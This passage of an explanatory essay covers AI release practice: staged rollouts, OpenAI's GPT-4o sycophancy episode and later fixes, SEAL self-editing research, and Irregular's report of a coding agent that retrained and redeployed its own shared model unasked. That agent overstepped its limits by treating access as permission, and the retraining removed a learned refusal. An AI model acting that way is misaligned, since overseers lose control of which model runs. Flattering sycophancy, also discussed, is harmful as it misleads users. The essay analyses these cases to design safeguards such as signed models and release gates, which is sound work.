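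If the results are good, the developer widens the release, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then half. Each increase can reveal problems under heavy load, harms too rare to appear earlier, and effects on small groups. But some harms take time to appear, so a week's trial will miss a security flaw that takes 60 days to surface, even with millions of users. OpenAI completed its general release about a day after starting it, which left little time to learn anything in between.

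The last stage is to roll back the update if something goes wrong. The developer should decide beforehand what result will trigger a rollback, since people who have worked on an update for months can easily find reasons to wait. Keeping the old version running for some users shows engineers that it still works and lets the developer keep comparing the two.

### How many uses it takes to see a rare harm

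If a harm occurs with probability p in each use, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, n is 299,572. Even if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users used it only once a week, such a harm would occur about 5,000 times a week.

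A service with 100 million conversations a day could collect 300,000 in three days by showing the candidate to 0.1% of users. An emergency department with 50,000 visits a year would need six years to reach the same number, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. Staged release can therefore uncover rare harms in a popular chatbot, but a hospital has almost no chance of finding equally rare harms this way.

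The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the harm. If reviewers read every conversation but notice only one case in five, they need about 1.5 million conversations for the same chance of noticing one. A single case doesn't show that the new version is worse, since the old one may cause the same harm. If the rate doubles from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the developer needs about 1.9 million uses of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

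Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of psychological distress. After August 2025 the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, a random group of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Even a modest trial would probably have included people at risk, but neither thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings nor return rates would have identified them.

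### Why a larger trial would not have helped

The fault in GPT-4o was common, so finding it didn't require a larger trial. A larger trial measures approval more precisely, which can strengthen the case for releasing the wrong version. Suppose users prefer the flattering version in 52% of side-by-side comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the developer can't be sure which version users prefer. With a million, the margin is a tenth of a point, and the developer can be almost certain that users prefer the flattering one.

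A much smaller sample would have been enough if people had graded the replies for sycophancy. If 10% of the candidate's replies were sycophantic, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A single sycophantic reply might not worry anybody, so comparing the candidate with the old version would be more convincing. If the old version's rate was 4%, about 220 graded replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

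The full release exposed the fault within two days because it produced a different kind of evidence from the A/B test. People posted whole replies in public and explained what was wrong with them, whereas the A/B test had recorded users' reactions only as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and return visits. OpenAI could have sought such explanations without a wider release by asking the users in its small trial for written comments.

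A longer trial might have worked better than a larger one. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Some people probably tire of constant praise, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that others came back for many hours a day. A longer trial could therefore still have favoured the flattering version if it measured only whether people returned.

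### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, is good evidence that the company added the tests. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the company also graded a random sample of real replies and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in replies to free users and 75% in replies to paid users. This measure, which was missing in April, assessed the replies themselves instead of whether users liked them.

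The improvement in the offline score is weaker evidence. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned the grader's criteria. The card doesn't state whether training and testing used the same grader. A fixed set of messages also can't show how sycophancy builds up when a user responds to the model's replies.

OpenAI later tested for related problems. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It has also announced small changes more openly. On 22 January 2026, for example, it published a note about making one model's default personality more conversational. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

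It is less clear whether a behaviour problem can now stop a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that a new default model did significantly worse on a self-harm test than its predecessor. In deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. An experiment with real users showed no increase in bad responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

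OpenAI had again given evidence from users more weight than a warning, but this decision was easier to defend than the one in 2025. The experiment measured bad responses instead of approval, and the new model did better on the self-harm test than the version from May 2026, which had broken policy in 14.8% of replies. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ordinary use, so the experiment had to be large for its result to be reassuring. OpenAI doesn't report its size alongside the result. The card's contents list has no separate entry for sycophancy.

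OpenAI still faces commercial pressure to keep users. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done better. OpenAI now also faces legal pressure in the other direction. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and other matters in June 2026.

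New tests can also miss faults that nobody has defined. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless one through several models. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The pattern spread to responses without that personality, and some of the model's outputs became training examples for later models.

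No test failed, but users and employees noticed the creatures. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so that model picked up the habit too. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 could not remove the habit from a model that had already learned it. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.

Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's models are now less sycophantic than many others but still far from free of the problem. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), GPT 5.4 was in the low to middle range for sycophancy, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the highest. Such rankings need caution because *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found, in an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, that small details of the prompt template can decide which model looks worse.

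*FIGS* avoids part of this difficulty by testing the same models under two system prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4% of 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy when given an ordinary prompt, and 3.1% when told to put accuracy first. But in another 110 scenarios, where the user deserved reassurance or agreement, its failure rate rose from 0.9% with the ordinary prompt to 15.5% with the accuracy prompt. A release gate that measured only sycophancy would have recorded the improvement but not the new fault.

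## Language models that start their own retraining

At Cursor and OpenAI, people decide when to retrain a model and set the conditions for releasing it. In some experiments, researchers give a language model a defined part of the retraining work, such as writing its own training material. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported that a coding agent had retrained and replaced the model it was running on, which nobody had asked it to do. The agent, a language model that edits programs and runs commands, was fixing a fault in another program at the time.

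### How SEAL writes its own training material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a method for teaching a model new facts. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit.
2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on these statements, using a small add-on set of weights.
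3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system repeats this for several self-edits of the same passage, then trains the original model to write more like the one whose copy answered best.

The system discards the copies, so at this stage the model mainly learns how to write useful training material. One round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit. These 750 runs took about six hours on two high-end processors.

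The model controls only the text it trains on. The researchers choose the passages, supply questions with known answers, and decide when training happens.

They tested SEAL on an open model with 7 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passage, first after learning one passage and then after learning 200 in a single training run:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
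|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so the rewriting matters. On single passages, SEAL beat the much larger GPT-4.1 by only 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions, which could be chance. Its 4.4-point lead on 200 passages is more convincing.

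Asking the untrained model for a "long list" of statements instead of a list raised its score to 49.3%, as large an improvement as reinforcement learning gave. Reinforcement learning still helped with the new wording, and the best combination of wording and training reached 55.6%. Zweiger and colleagues put the gain from reinforcement learning at roughly 6 to 11 points for every wording they tried, but their figures show only 2.5 points for the long list.

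In a second experiment, a smaller model chose settings for its own training, such as the learning rate, to solve visual puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 29 of its 40 attempts (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20%) before. The researchers had selected the eight puzzles because good settings were known to solve them. Settings chosen by people solved all eight.

### Forgetting over eight edits

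SEAL is meant to lead to models that keep learning, so the researchers also applied eight self-edits in a row, each for a new passage. After each edit, they retested the model on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on them declined gradually as edits accumulated but never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward does nothing to discourage this catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for doing worse on earlier tasks.

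The test measured only whether the model forgot passages, but an edit could also damage an ability that none of the questions cover. For example, if one self-edit raised accuracy on a passage to 45% and changed nothing else, while another raised it to 47% but made the model refuse 90% of harmful requests instead of 98%, SEAL would reward the second.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which most text doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write the questions too. That would let SEAL learn from far more text but remove the only independent check. If the model misread a passage, it could put the same mistake into its training statements and its answer key, then get every question right. *Survival is the Only Reward*, a 2026 paper on self-training, makes the general point that a system generating its own data has no built-in way to tell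 good data from bad.

### Later work on self-editing

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. In principle, a self-edit could collect data or rewrite the software around the model. In the experiments, however, the model produces only training data and settings, as in SEAL, and a fixed procedure applies them.

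*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) is about models that edit weights, and its tests include repairing a damaged copy of the model. If a model changes its weights directly, reviewers lose the readable text that SEAL gives them, which shows what each update was supposed to teach.

These methods don't yet amount to runaway self-improvement. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Wen finds no demonstration that this process reliably accelerates, and lists independent validation among the main constraints.

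Agents can retrain models well when someone else sets the task and the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained another model to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The agents proposed the methods and the data. Their best methods significantly reduced the faults, largely preserved the model's general abilities, and outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a benchmark kept out of the agents' search.

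### A repair that replaced the model

The coding agent in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* had no such assignment. Irregular used one open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download, to power both an application that translated plain English into a query language and the coding agent that maintained it. The application and the agent loaded the same set of weights.

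Irregular had invented the query language, so the model could not have learned it beforehand. The application initially got 0% of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, the weights and the means of deploying a model.

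The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. From then on, the application and every new instance of the agent used the new version.

Irregular compared different agents and environments and found that access to the weights and training tools made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning, while a clear way to fix the application itself made them less likely to. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Irregular's executive summary describes frequency only in these relative terms, without a rate that an operator could use to estimate risk.

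The agent didn't break a rule in the instructions Irregular describes. Fine-tuning is a reasonable way to fix a model that doesn't know a language, and a human engineer might have suggested it. But an engineer would normally be expected to ask before replacing a model that other services use. The experiment is evidence that an agent can treat access as permission. It doesn't show that the agent wanted to change itself, since changing the model was one way to finish the job.

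### Lost refusals and stored information

Irregular found two side effects that a test of query translation would miss. First, retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Narrow fine-tuning can do this even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Because the application and the agent shared a model, both lost the refusal, and a later agent could then carry out a request that the earlier one would have turned down.

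The second was that the updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Suppose a hospital's coding agent trains a model on old requests from doctors, some of which contain patients' names. Even if the hospital restricts access to the request log or deletes it, the model could still reveal the names, including to users of a service who were never allowed to see the log. Rolling back the model would not retract answers it has already given, and any remaining copy of the retrained weights would still hold the names.

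Both effects are hard to find afterwards. A reviewer can read a changed line of code but has to test changed weights, and has to think of the right test. Irregular's experiments show that these effects can happen, but not how often an ordinary repair would cause them.

### From the test environment to ordinary deployments

To replace its own model in ordinary use, an agent must have access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, choose to retrain, and complete the update. Irregular supplied the access, so its results are evidence only about whether an agent would choose to retrain and could complete the update. Even this evidence is limited, because the invented language made retraining unusually attractive, whereas many real faults are in the surrounding code, where a programmer can see what to fix.

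Most of the risk therefore depends on access. A company that uses a model through a supplier's online service usually can't overwrite the supplier's weights, and neither can its coding agent. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes agents that alter their own weights as real in research but rare in companies. Irregular says more organisations are hosting capable open models themselves because of cost, data security and control. Irregular also sells products or services related to these systems, and neither company gives a count of affected deployments.

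The experiment refutes the assumption that a model will stay fixed as long as nobody tells an agent to train it. An operator whose agent has all the access it needs to train the model can't rely on that assumption, whatever the average rate of unprompted training elsewhere.

### Permission to train and permission to release

Irregular argues that even when training and deployment are each legitimate, combining them can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all, and how people evaluate and approve the result.

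The simplest way to apply this is to separate permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. A hospital could let its agent train a candidate model on a separate machine, using approved data, but deny it write access to the location from which the live system loads its model. The agent could still discover that fine-tuning fixes the fault, but it would have to submit the candidate for release, as a human developer would.

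The hospital also needs a record of which version it approved. A common method in computer security is to calculate a short fingerprint of the model file, which changes if any part of the file changes. The person who approves the release signs this fingerprint with a secret key. Before the server loads a model, it recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. If an agent has replaced the file, the check fails and the server does not load it. The agent must not have access to the key, or it could sign its own version.

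A valid signature proves only that the file is the approved one, so the approval still has to rest on good tests. In Irregular's set-up, a test of the query language alone could pass a model that had stopped refusing a request it used to refuse. The hospital would have to test every service that shares the model, and keep the test cases where the agent can't read or edit them. It also shouldn't use another instance of the retrained model as the only judge, because that instance might have the same fault.

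Finally, a person has to decide whether to release the candidate. That decision offers little protection if the request is labeled "fix incorrect query results" and appears among dozens of routine code changes. The request should make clear that the model itself will change, and list the services that use it, the data the agent trained it on and its test results. The reviewer can then consider whether a smaller repair to the application would be enough.

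### When another route bypasses the release gate

A release gate has no effect on models that bypass it. Suppose two of the 20 replacement models a hospital produces each year are harmful, and its gate blocks 95% of harmful models. If all 20 go through the gate, the expected number of harmful releases is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year.

Now suppose a coding agent makes a quarter of the replacements directly, and these are as likely to be harmful as the rest:

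harmful releases = 2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.575 a year

The number is almost six times as high, although the gate works as before. A perfect gate would reduce the number only to 0.5, because all the remaining harm comes through the other route.

An unrecorded replacement can also make the gate's later checks less reliable. Suppose the last approved version refused 98% of harmful requests, and an agent replaces it with one that refuses 60%. If the gate compares the next candidate with the running model and allows a drop of two percentage points, a candidate that refuses 59% can pass. The hospital can avoid this by comparing candidates with the signed, approved version and setting a fixed minimum refusal rate. An unrecorded replacement would also leave the hospital with no reason to recheck its safety monitors, since its records would show that the model hadn't changed.

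The signature check therefore belongs on the server that loads the model, where it applies to every model file, whether or not the file came from the official release process. It also has to cover add-on weights, which can change a model's behaviour without changing the main file. An agent with administrator rights on that server could still switch the check off or point the application to a different server, so the hospital has to run the agent under an account that can do neither.
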